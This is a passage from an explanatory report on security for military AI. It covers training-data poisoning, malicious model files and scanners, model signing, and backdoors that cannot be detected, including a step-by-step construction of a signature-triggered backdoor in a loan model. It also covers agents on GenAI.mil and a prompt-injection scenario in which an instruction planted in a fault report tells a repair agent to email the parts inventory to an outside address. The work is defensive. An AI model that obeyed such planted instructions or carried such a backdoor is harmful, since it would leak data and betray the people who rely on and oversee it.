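- *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites earlier work in which three of four kinds of poisoning outlasted later training, with 0.1% poison.

The studies might disagree because they taught different behaviours to models of different sizes. Until someone tests this on much larger models, the owner of a military system should not rely on later training to undo the effects of poisoned data.

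### Authentic documents and sound ones

To sign a document digitally, the supplier computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed the document and that nobody has changed it since. A document that passes this check is authentic, but it may still be unfit for a model to learn from, because it could have been poisoned before the supplier signed it.

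Like the contractor's false fault report, each of the 250 documents can pass every access check. A person or a program has to examine a document's contents to find out whether it is sound.

Suppose a supplier delivers 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a reviewer reads a random 1%. The chance that the sample misses all 250 is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the reviewer has a 92% chance of reading at least one. But the reviewer also has to recognise it. If that happens 5% of the time, the result is very different:

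chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)²⁵⁰ ≈ 12%

A 1% sample of this corpus contains a million documents. At one a minute, one person would need about eight years of full-time work to read them. For a 90% chance of detection, reviewers would have to read 18% of the corpus, which would take about 150 years of work. A reviewer who wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000 would also raise about 1,000 false alarms in each 1% sample, and would catch an average of one poisoned document for every eight such samples.

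The 5% is an assumption. It would be far too low for the October experiment, because anyone can see that a page of random tokens is odd, but it may be about right for carefully written poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short, ordinary-looking answers written by a biased model. The new models picked up the bias, such as one in favor of the United Kingdom, although the researchers had removed every answer that visibly expressed it. Four filters, including a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked, each caught less than 6% of the poisoned answers, about the same share as they wrongly removed from clean data. The researchers did not test human reviewers.

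Filters have done much better on other kinds of data. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes one for multimodal data, such as images with captions. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it caught 98.4% of the poisoned samples on average and wrongly removed 5.4% of the clean ones. If a filter did that well on text, only about 4 of the 250 documents would get through. An attacker would have to plant more than 15,000 to get 250 through, compared with 266 against a filter that catches 6%. An owner can't know in advance how much a filter will catch, because that depends on the attack.

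### What the NSA and its partners recommend

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is the main official guidance on the subject. The agency wrote it with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including military contractors and the owners of national security systems.

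Two of the attacks in the guidance exploit the way people assemble datasets from the web. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents separately. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys an expired domain on the list and changes its contents, so later users download something different from what the curator saw. Buying enough domains for this attack can cost as little as $60. In frontrunning, an attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before someone takes a scheduled copy, so editors don't have time to undo the change. By one estimate, attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

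The table matches NSA's main measures to the attacks they can stop. The last column is largely inference.

| Measure | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The curator records a hash of each item, and users check it when they download | Split-view poisoning | Poison that was there when the curator made the hash |
| Websites copy pages in random order, or freeze edits for review first | Frontrunning | Subtle edits that reviewers miss |
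| Whoever revises a dataset signs the revision | Changes by anyone without a valid key | A false report signed by its real author |
| A signed provenance ledger accepts new entries but no deletions | Secret changes to stored data | Poison from a trusted source, until someone finds it |
| Training runs on trusted infrastructure with zero trust and secure enclaves (protected areas for processing) | Tampering by an intruder during storage or training | Data that was bad on arrival |
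| Developers trust a web item only if it appears on many sites | Poison on one site or a few | The same poison on many sites |
| Software looks for anomalies before training | Crude poison, such as gibberish | Poison that looks ordinary |

The measures are strongest against tampering that happens after data is approved. NSA recommends checking the database's certificate before every training run and, if the check fails, stopping the run and auditing the whole database. This would stop an intruder who slipped 250 documents into a finished dataset, unless the intruder also controlled the signing keys.

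NSA acknowledges that provenance data alone doesn't show whether content is "true", and calls filtering web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor". Organisations without the resources to check such data properly should avoid it until better safeguards exist.

Organisations that start from another company's general model, like the owner of the repair chatbot, never handle the web data themselves. NSA advises them to require a certificate that the training data contains no known compromised material. The word "known" weakens this assurance a great deal, because a company could honestly sign the certificate while its data contained 250 poisoned documents that nobody had noticed.

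The October experiment also undercuts NSA's suggestion to add clean data so that it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. More than 20 times as much clean text made no difference to the gibberish backdoor. Dilution may work against other attacks, though. Draganov and colleagues found that their attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

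NSA's advice on monitoring has a similar gap. According to NSA, a slow decline in a model's performance probably means that real-world conditions have changed, while a sudden decline more likely points to an attack. But a backdoor causes neither kind of decline until someone uses the trigger.

### What provenance can still do

Signatures and provenance still help against poisoning because they reduce the number of people who can do it. Anyone with an internet connection can try to poison web text, but only people with an account can add to the Department's fault reports. An outsider would have to recruit an account holder or steal an account, and zero trust makes stealing one harder. Contributors also know that their names are on everything they submit.

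Provenance records help most after a reviewer finds the first poisoned document. If all 250 came from one source, the owner can look up that source, remove everything it supplied, and retrain the model. Without the records, the owner would know that the data was poisoned but would still have to find the other 249 documents. Retraining a small fine-tuned chatbot is affordable, but the owner of a general model that took months to train might well hesitate to do it.

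The Department is in a stronger position with data it collects itself, partly because there is less of it. Suppose the chatbot learns from 20,000 fault reports, and a dishonest contractor wrote 90 of them. One person reading a report a minute could read them all in about two months. Even if this reader recognised only 5% of the false reports, the chance of catching at least one would be 99% (1 − 0.95⁹⁰). The calculation assumes that missing one false report doesn't make the reader more likely to miss the others. If all 90 contain the same well-hidden error, a reader who misses it once may miss it every time, so a second reader should have different expertise.

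Because the number of poisoned examples matters so much, the owner could also limit how many reports from each account go into the training set. With a limit of 20, a poisoner who needed 90 reports would have to control five accounts. But the best mechanics may write the most reports, and the chatbot would learn less from them.

Access checks can also limit the damage after training. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents with least privilege and having a person confirm risky commands. Their backdoor works only if the agent can reach the attacker's address, so an agent in a network zone with no route to the internet could not download the program, even if it had learned the trigger. These controls protect much less against a chatbot that gives advice, because dangerous advice about oil pressure passes through the same permitted channel as helpful advice.

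### Data the enemy can stage

Much of the Department's own data consists of observations of an adversary, who can influence the data without accessing any computer. In a hypothetical example, a drone photographs roads behind enemy lines, and a model trained on the pictures learns to tell trucks from missile launchers. The camera digitally signs each picture at capture, and the system checks and logs every transfer and access.

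The enemy knows the drone's route, so for several months its soldiers park ordinary trucks in the open with a yellow square painted on each roof. Analysts correctly label each picture "truck". The model may learn to rely on the square, which is easier to detect than the shape of a vehicle. If it does, the enemy can paint yellow squares on its launchers, and the model will classify them as trucks.

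The pictures in this dataset are all authentic and correctly labeled. The enemy deceives by controlling what gets photographed, so verifying signatures or rechecking labels wouldn't reveal it. The experiments on language models don't show how many pictures the enemy would need. Armed forces already use the same idea when they reserve some radar settings for wartime, so that an enemy who records their signals in peacetime learns the wrong pattern.

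The Department could make such staging harder by combining sensors, since paint that fools a camera has little effect on a radar image. Engineers could also paste the square onto old pictures of launchers and see whether the model changed its answer, but only if they already suspected the square. Provenance records would help them suspect it by showing that every truck with a square came from the same few roads on a predictable route.

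NSA's remedy for frontrunning, making data collection unpredictable, also applies here. Wikipedia can copy its pages in random order so that an attacker can't time an edit, and the Department can vary when and where its drones fly. The enemy would then have to keep the squares on its trucks everywhere and all the time, and spies or passers-by might notice them.

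## Model files from public repositories: signing, scanning and hidden backdoors

The owner of the repair chatbot could download its general model for free from Hugging Face, a public website where anyone can publish a model. The site hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). A downloaded file may contain malicious code that runs as soon as an engineer opens it, and its weights may contain a backdoor. Engineers can avoid most of the malicious code by choosing a safer file format. Backdoors are much harder to rule out. Cryptographers have proved that, in some kinds of model, a dishonest trainer can hide one so well that no practical test will find it.

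### How opening a model can run a program

A trained model is mostly numbers, but many models come in a format called pickle, which can save almost any object from a Python program. A pickle file contains instructions as well as numbers. When an engineer loads the model, Python follows the instructions to rebuild the object, and some of them fetch a function and run it. Legitimate files need this to reconstruct parts of the model, such as a layer of a neural network, but an attacker can use it to run commands on the engineer's computer.

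The code runs before anyone queries the model, with all the permissions of the person or program that loaded the file. If an engineer with access to the fault reports opens a malicious file, the code can use the engineer's approved laptop to request those reports. The requests would pass the access checks, though least privilege would limit what the code could reach.

### Malicious files on Hugging Face

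In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs (2025) reported two malicious models on Hugging Face. Both were pickle files that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's, through which the attacker can send commands. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop this, because the connection starts inside the network. The attackers had corrupted the files to get them past the site's defenses, but a broken pickle file can still run code. Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours, and the scanner's developers improved it to recognize such files, according to CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of software supply chain attacks.

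A year later, a file posing as a version of Qwen2, a popular language model, stayed on the site for three days. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reports that the file was downloaded 108 times and that every scanner on the site had either found no problem or not yet finished. The file was only 10.2 kilobytes, far too small to contain a language model. This account comes from one person's web page and appears not to have been confirmed by anyone else.

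*Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes an earlier batch of models flagged as malicious, about 20% of which opened a reverse shell. Many seemed to come from a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have uploaded them as tests rather than as attacks. But *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that other files have stolen passwords, and that one study found the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year.

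In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues also examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories (each a model's page and its files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 44.9% contained a pickle file. Repositories that offered only pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month.

In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) counted only popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. They found pickle in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%, including models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The two figures suggest that a team choosing a new model can usually avoid the format. They don't show that use of pickle fell by four-fifths in a year, because the earlier figure includes old repositories that people still download.

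### Formats that hold only numbers

The simplest defense is a file format with no instructions in it. Hugging Face released one, Safetensors, in 2022. A Safetensors file consists of a header and the model's numbers, and the header describes how to arrange them. *CryptoTensors* (2025) reports that many leading models now use Safetensors by default.

In March 2026, the NSA and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom advised organisations to use safer formats like this wherever possible. They write in NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a guide to AI supply chains, that such formats rarely have significant downsides.

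A Safetensors file runs no code when loaded, but other files in the same repository might. Models with unusual designs often come with Python programs that the user's computer must run. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found such programs in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%), including those of important models such as DeepSeek-R1. Users normally have to turn on a setting to allow these programs to run, and someone in a hurry may do so without reading the code.

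Old pickle files also tend to stay in a repository after its owner adds a safer version, so an engineer can still load the unsafe one. An attacker can hide pieces of malware among the weights, where antivirus software may not scan. The pieces do nothing until another program reassembles them, but an intruder can use them to bring malware into a network. A safe format does not prevent backdoors, because a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers.

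### Scanners and restricted loaders

A team that needs a pickle file can scan it before loading it. Most scanners check for a list of functions that an attacker might use, so they can miss functions that aren't on the list. A restricted loader opens the file but refuses to run any function outside a list of safe ones. PyTorch, the main software library for building models, now uses one by default.

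Kellas and colleagues compared four tools on 84 malicious files and 252 harmless ones. The malicious set included both real attacks and files made for testing.

| Tool | Type | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Harmless files rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Scanner | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's loader | Restricted loader | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0 | 51 |

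PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues built themselves, analyzes the source code of the library that made a model to determine which functions a benign file would need. They warn that an attacker might still combine permitted functions into an attack, so the zeros are encouraging but don't prove that restricted loaders stop every attack.

PyTorch's loader also refused more than a third of the harmless files, and one text-analysis library turns it off so that its models will load. The loader offers little protection if engineers routinely disable it.

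Scanners have a similar problem with false alarms. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files. On Hugging Face, 2,998 of the 8,859 files with a scan result were labelled "caution". An engineer who sees warnings on about a third of files will probably stop reading them. The site had labelled another 21 files "unsafe", all of which Qin and colleagues counted as harmless.

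Their own scanner, DITTO, follows how a file uses each function instead of just checking the function's name. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. This is a large improvement, though they also assembled the test files. While building DITTO, they discovered a way to hide a dangerous function from existing scanners. There are likely to be others, so a file that passes a scan may still be malicious.

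### Hashes and signatures

If a publisher posts a model's hash on the same page as the model, an attacker with the publisher's password can replace both. A digital signature is better because the attacker also needs the signer's key or login.

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first full version of a tool for signing models (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The tool works with models of any format or size. A large model usually consists of many files, and one signature can cover all of them, so swapping a single file makes the signature check fail. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue is adopting the standard.

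Signers can use a long-lived secret key, but they have to protect it for years. They can also use Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an online account. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a user checks such a signature by naming the identity that should have signed the model and the company that vouches for that identity. The tool then compares both with the signature.

The chatbot's owner must check who signed a model as well as whether the signature is valid, because whoever uploaded the false Qwen2 model could have signed it with a valid signature. The owner therefore needs to draw up a list of acceptable signers. Even with such a list, a thief who can log in to a trusted publisher's account can sign as that publisher.

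A valid signature on a model, like one on a training document, doesn't show that the contents are safe. When Google (2023) promoted model signing, it acknowledged that signatures give users confidence in a model but leave some questions about it unanswered.

### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials, a list of what went into a model, could supply some of the missing information. It might name the general model the developers started from, the datasets, the software libraries and the known limitations. NCSC-NZ advises organisations to require one from suppliers and keep it up to date.

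The Army explored asking its suppliers for full lists of what went into their models, including datasets. In 2024 it scaled this back to a short summary card after companies objected that full lists would expose trade secrets. A summary is easier to get, but it may leave out a dataset that later turns out to matter.

The list proves little, because the supplier writes it and the buyer usually can't check it against the weights. Like provenance records, it helps most after someone has found a problem. If a public dataset turned out to be poisoned, the Department could use good lists to find every model trained on it quickly, without having to ask each supplier. A signature on the list would at least stop someone from quietly deleting the dataset's name after the discovery. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry paper, proposes tamper-proof records of this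 kind.

### Isolated loading and an internal registry

An engineer who must open a suspicious file can do so on a separate machine with no passwords, no useful data and no connection to the rest of the network. Qin and colleagues tested files in an isolated container, a walled-off part of a computer. A reverse shell can't connect back to the attacker from a machine with no route to the internet. But a file that does no harm there may still be unsafe, since malicious code can wait for a certain date or check whether it is on a test machine.

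Isolation is most useful for converting files. An engineer can load a pickle file on an isolated machine, save only its numbers in Safetensors format, and then destroy the machine, so the pickle file's instructions never enter the main network.

All these checks work better if nobody can skip them. NCSC-NZ advises organisations to keep a registry of specific model versions that they have verified, tested and approved. The registry can also serve as a policy enforcement point for models. For the repair chatbot, this could work as follows:

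1. Engineers' laptops and the training cluster cannot download models from the internet. Only an import service can.
2. The import service places a new model in an isolated zone, checks the signature against the list of acceptable signers, and scans the files.
3. It converts any pickle file to Safetensors and runs a fixed set of tests.
4. A person approves the result, and the registry stores the model with its hash and bill of materials.
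5. The serving endpoint loads a model only if its hash is on the approved list.

This approach fits zero trust well because each step is an access decision based on evidence. It would have stopped the file that posed as Qwen2, since the uploader would not have been on the list. However, engineers who wait a week for approval may be tempted to copy a model from a personal laptop. If a registry approves a model with a hidden backdoor, it will also distribute that backdoor to every team that requests the model.

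### Protecting the weights in use

Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a computer normally has to decrypt them in its memory to run the model. An intruder who controls the cloud platform, as one source said the Cloud One hackers did, might then copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the processor keep the weights in a protected area of memory that even the platform's administrators can't read.

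Before sending the weights there, the owner needs to know that the protected area is genuine and is running the right software. This is the purpose of attestation:

1. As the protected area starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, such as the firmware, the operating system and the program that runs the model. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
2. The owner sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old measurement.
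3. The hardware signs the measurement and the random number with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The owner's key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value. If they match, it releases the key that decrypts the weights.

The signed measurement covers which software started and its configuration. It covers the weights only if the designers include them, for instance by having the measured program refuse any file with the wrong hash. It doesn't show that the software is free of flaws or that the model gives good advice, and a backdoored model runs normally on attested hardware. Researchers have since shown that someone with physical access to such hardware can tap its memory and extract secret keys.

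### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Even when the format is safe, the signature is valid and the hardware is genuine, there is still the danger that whoever trained the model was dishonest. A careful laboratory may not be able to rule this out by examining the finished model.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that this is sometimes impossible. They use the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell secret approvals, and can build them in with the same kind of digital signature that protects model files:

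1. The company trains an honest model. It also creates a secret key for making signatures and a public key for checking them.
2. It adds a small component that treats part of every loan application as a message, and some unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount, as a possible signature.
3. If the signature is not valid, the honest model decides. If it is valid, the component changes the answer.
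4. For a paying customer, the company signs the message and adjusts the unimportant details to contain the signature.

The bank can test the model on millions of applications and never set off the backdoor, because setting it off would require forging a signature. If each random guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being valid, someone making a billion guesses a second since the beginning of the universe would have about a one in a trillion chance of having found a valid signature.

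The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they do, and nearly all modern cryptography depends on them. The construction works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), but it guarantees secrecy only against someone who can only send the model inputs and see its answers. A bank with the weights might notice the extra component, although it still couldn't find an input that triggers it.

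Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from someone who has all the weights and training data. The trainer follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with the initial random numbers. No efficient program can then distinguish the result from an honestly trained model. This stronger result covers only networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than a language model, and it relies on more specific assumptions. One version assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, and the other that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network.

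*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) brings the theory closer to practice by extending it to networks with many layers, provided that the first layer consists of fixed random numbers and the others meet certain limits. The trainer holds a secret pattern that can be added to any input to change it greatly while leaving the output almost the same. Even a detector with unlimited computing power could barely tell the backdoored weights from honest ones. If the first layer reduces *n* numbers to *m*, the detector's advantage is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring smaller factors. Reducing a million numbers to 100 would give a limit of about 1%.

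Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, hid backdoors in standard image classifiers that others had trained. The trigger worked more than 93% of the time on one common set of images, and three existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing. The attack lowered the models' accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable compares the backdoored model with the original plus some random noise, so an owner who had the original's hash would notice the change at once. Signatures therefore stop this attack if an intruder adds the backdoor after signing, but not if the signer adds it.

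A theoretical method for hiding such a backdoor covers large language models, but Choudhary and colleagues note that it relies on a way of scrambling programs that remains impractical. These results don't prove that anyone can hide one in a large language model today, but they do show that a laboratory can't promise to find every backdoor merely by testing harder.

The limit also applies to dishonest trainers more than to outsiders who poison training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor taught only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot have this kind of secrecy. If a model can learn the trigger from the examples, so can a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. However, a defender may not have those examples until after an attack.

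### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) offer a partial defense against hidden backdoors, which is to avoid giving the model the exact input that an attacker may have chosen. They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see.

They explain it with a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. Suppose the program works with the numbers 0 to 99 and starts again at 0 after 99. To add 30 and 45 safely, the user picks a random number, say 80, and asks three questions instead of one:

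- 30 + 80 = 110, which becomes 10.
- 45 − 80 = −35, which becomes 65.
- 10 + 65 = 75, the correct answer.

The random number cancels out. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so one attempt is less reliable than asking directly. But a user who repeats the process 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer will be wrong about 1% of the time. This works even if the program always gets 30 + 45 wrong, and the user doesn't need to know which questions it gets wrong.

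Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods can remove a backdoor's effect when the correct answers nearly follow certain simple mathematical rules, such as a straight line or a polynomial. Repair advice follows no such rule, and no one knows how to split a question about oil pressure into random questions whose answers add up to the right answer.

A buyer can average a model's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input, which cancels a backdoor trigger that depends on tiny details. But a trainer who knows how large the alterations are can choose a bigger trigger. A buyer could also supply the random numbers for training and demand a mathematical proof that the trainer followed the agreed steps. This would block backdoors that depend on tampering with randomness, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This method also suits a buyer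 who is only renting computers better than one who relies on the trainer's expertise.

NCSC-NZ suggests altering a model before use by fine-tuning it or removing some of its weights, which often reduces its performance. The agencies say this can help reduce some attacks, and it could well break up malware hidden in the weights. It is less dependable against a backdoor planted by a careful trainer. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoor in some cases but not in others, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how to build a network that ordinary further training does not change at all.

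As with poisoned data, the practical way to protect the repair chatbot is to limit what a backdoor could do. The owner also has to choose a supplier. Checking the signature removes the need to trust everyone who might have touched the file on its way from the trainer, but the owner still has to trust the company that signed it, its employees, and the security of the computers on which it trained the model.

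## GenAI.mil: AI agents that act with a user's access

Limiting what a model can do is the practical protection against a hidden backdoor, but the Department has been letting its models do more. GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to the whole workforce, also lets staff build AI agents, and they deployed hundreds of thousands in its first six months. An agent works with access that someone deliberately granted, so an attacker who gets it to read one planted sentence may not need to break in. Good credentials limit the damage and make it easier to trace, but stopping the attack also requires a check outside the model on where each piece of data came from and where it is going.

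### The platform and its agents

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government (War Department, 2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all staff to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok joined Gemini on 31 August 2026. Anthropic's Claude was also supposed to join, but a dispute between the company and the Department kept it out (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

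All three products may handle controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but is still restricted by law or policy, such as many personnel records and technical drawings. They are approved at Impact Level 5, the Department's highest level for cloud systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. What staff type into ChatGPT Mil stays in its own environment, and OpenAI does not train on it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. Officials also plan to put the leading models on the secret and top secret networks.

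James Mazol, a senior research official, said on 22 September 2026 that 1.7 million of the Department's 3 million people had used the site, about half a million of them nearly every day. According to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, only about 80,000 had been using generative AI of any kind when the administration took office. Two days later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that weekly figure. The site can't have more users in one week than it has ever had in total, so Mazol's figure was probably out of date, or the two officials were counting different things.

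Staff have been able to build agents since March 2026, when Google added a tool called Agent Designer. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the tool builds an agent to do it. Examples in Kelly's *Gemini for Government* (2026) include drafting award submissions and breaking a large project into a checklist. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, the agents can take in data from various sources, and users can share the agents they build with a team. The Department of War lists a similar feature, custom GPTs, among ChatGPT Mil's core functions.

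Nobody has published an exact recent count of the agents. The last precise number from an official was 103,000 in mid-April, less than five weeks after the launch, in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). In June, the Department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) wrote of "hundreds of thousands". Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page that Google sponsored, says staff have deployed more than half a million. The official figures make that number plausible, but Google has a commercial interest in promoting the agents.

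There were 1.1 million sessions with the agents in the April count, an average of about 11 per agent, where a session is one person's use of one agent. Since a popular agent can have thousands of sessions in a week, many others must have had only one or two before their builders forgot them. A forgotten agent is harmless unless it still has access to something, in which case it is an account that nobody is monitoring.

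Some of the most popular agents do staff work, such as drafting a report on the lessons of an operation, and a person should review the draft before submitting it. Other agents analyse images, financial data or strategy documents. An agent that only writes drafts or analyses can't do much damage by itself, but usage may expand because short-handed teams have a good reason to let agents do the next step as well. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reports that Jacob Glassman, another research official, said staff were under pressure to use the platform because the Department had lost people and the war with Iran had added work. Glassman described a short-handed team that used it to write a report to Congress and called the result its best in five years.

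### Whose name goes in the log

A policy decision point must identify the requester before it can decide whether to grant access, and with an agent it is unclear who the requester is. Suppose a mechanic named Lee uses the truck-repair chatbot, which now has tools, and asks it to read fault report 318 and order the part the report calls for. Lee's own account can read the battalion's fault reports, order parts for up to $5,000, see the parts inventory and send email. Someone has planted an instruction in report 318 to email the inventory to an outside address.

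The easiest arrangement is to let the agent use Lee's login. The agent then has all of Lee's access, although the task needs very little of it. If the model follows the planted line, the email goes out and the log lists Lee as the sender. Lee may have trouble proving otherwise. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, describes people giving agents their personal and work credentials as a common pattern. An agent that runs on an employee's own laptop under the employee's account has the same problem.

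The agent could instead have its own identity, as a non-person entity with a separate certificate and permissions. The log would then distinguish the agent's actions from Lee's. An administrator could also withhold permission to send email, so the planted line would have no effect. But one agent may serve every mechanic on the base, and it would then need access to every battalion's reports. A mechanic from another unit who can't open report 318 might learn its contents by asking the agent. Unless the agent's software also records who asked, the log shows only that the agent read the report.

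A delegated credential combines the two identities and limits them to one task. It could work like this:

1. Lee logs in, and the agent proves its own identity with its own secret key.
2. An authorisation service looks up what Lee may do, what the agent may do, and what the task requires. It keeps only the permissions that appear on all three lists.
3. The service issues a credential that names both Lee and the agent. It covers report 318 and one order of up to $500, and it expires after ten minutes.
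4. The agent presents the credential with every request and signs the request with its key. A thief who copies the credential without the key can't use it.
5. The enforcement point checks the credential each time and writes both names in the log.

In symbols, if *U*, *A* and *T* are the permissions of the user, the agent and the task, the credential carries

*U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

where ∩ means "what they have in common". This would settle the question that the Department's tailoring guide left open, of whose permissions a chatbot should use when it fetches a document.

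| How the agent identifies itself | What the log records for the order | What happens to the planted email |
|---|---|---|
| Lee's login | Lee read report 318. Lee ordered a sensor. | It goes out, and the log names Lee as the sender. |
| Its own identity | Repair agent 7 read report 318. Repair agent 7 ordered a sensor. | It goes out only if the agent has permission to send email. The log names the agent but not Lee. |
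| Delegated credential | Repair agent 7, for Lee, task 5521, read report 318. The same agent, for Lee, under the same task, ordered a sensor. | The enforcement point refuses it and records the attempt. |

The delegated credential is the best of these options, and engineers can build much of it today. NIST points to OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most buttons that let one website use an account on another. It also points to newer extensions that can narrow a permission each time one program passes it to the next.

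It still leaves a gap in step 2, because somebody has to decide what the task requires. If the model decides after reading the report, the planted line can influence the list. If Lee or the software fixes the list beforehand, the agent can't finish the job when the truck turns out to need two parts. A planted line can also change the part number and make the agent order the wrong $400 sensor, which the credential allows.

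When the Department announced GenAI.mil and Agent Designer, it did not explain which arrangement its agents use. The choice is especially important for shared agents. For example, a sergeant might give an agent a folder of personnel files and then share the agent with the team. If the agent answers with the sergeant's access, everyone on the team can get information from those files.

### What NIST and the NSA advise

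NIST is working on this problem but has not finished. In February 2026 it published a concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, setting out the questions for a possible demonstration project. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since released a summary of the comments and is still collecting more, as NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI.)

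Booth and colleagues ask how to apply zero trust principles to agents, and how to define least privilege for a program whose actions nobody can fully predict when they install it. They also ask how sensitive data becomes once an agent has combined it, and whether the user may see the result. Suppose an agent summarises 200 routine repair records for a mechanic who may read each of them. Each access check covers a single harmless record, but the summary might show that one battalion is getting all its trucks ready at once, which suggests that it is about to deploy.

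In its later post, NIST warns against relying too much on human approval. Users who are repeatedly asked for permission learn to click "allow" without reading. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending login prompts to someone's phone until the person gives in. NIST mentions that AI companies are working on a possible remedy, in which the user approves a "flight plan" for the whole task at the start.

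The NSA has gone further, with cybersecurity agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Their joint guidance appeared on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), one of the agencies involved. In Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the agencies tell organisations to:

- give each agent its own cryptographic identity, and refuse access to any agent missing from a central registry;
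- compare the registry regularly with the agents that are actually running, which would expose the forgotten ones;
- check policy at a central decision point for every action, because a permission granted when the agent started may no longer be appropriate;
- stop agents from changing their own privileges or writing to the logs.

This approach applies zero trust to agents, and the agencies recommend following NIST's zero trust publication. A team that adopted all four measures could answer most of the questions an investigator would ask after an incident. But the agencies admit that the logs can be hard to search, because an agent's long chains of reasoning fill them with repetitive text in which a person may miss the relevant line.

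They also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Yet the Department, which includes the NSA, advertises agents that turn images containing controlled unclassified information into memos. That information is sensitive by definition, so the task doesn't meet the second condition, even if an analyst's check of the memo keeps the risk low. Some officials consider falling behind an adversary the greater danger. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the AI office, told a conference that the Department doesn't have "the luxury" of a deliberate approach.

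An unnamed official told Breaking Defense that the approval at Impact Level 5 demonstrates "rigorous security controls". That is probably true of the environment that stores the data. But according to the tailoring guide, the Department authorises the infrastructure around a model and only assesses the model itself. Even if the environment keeps outsiders from opening a restricted file, an agent inside it could still send them the file.

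### The confused deputy

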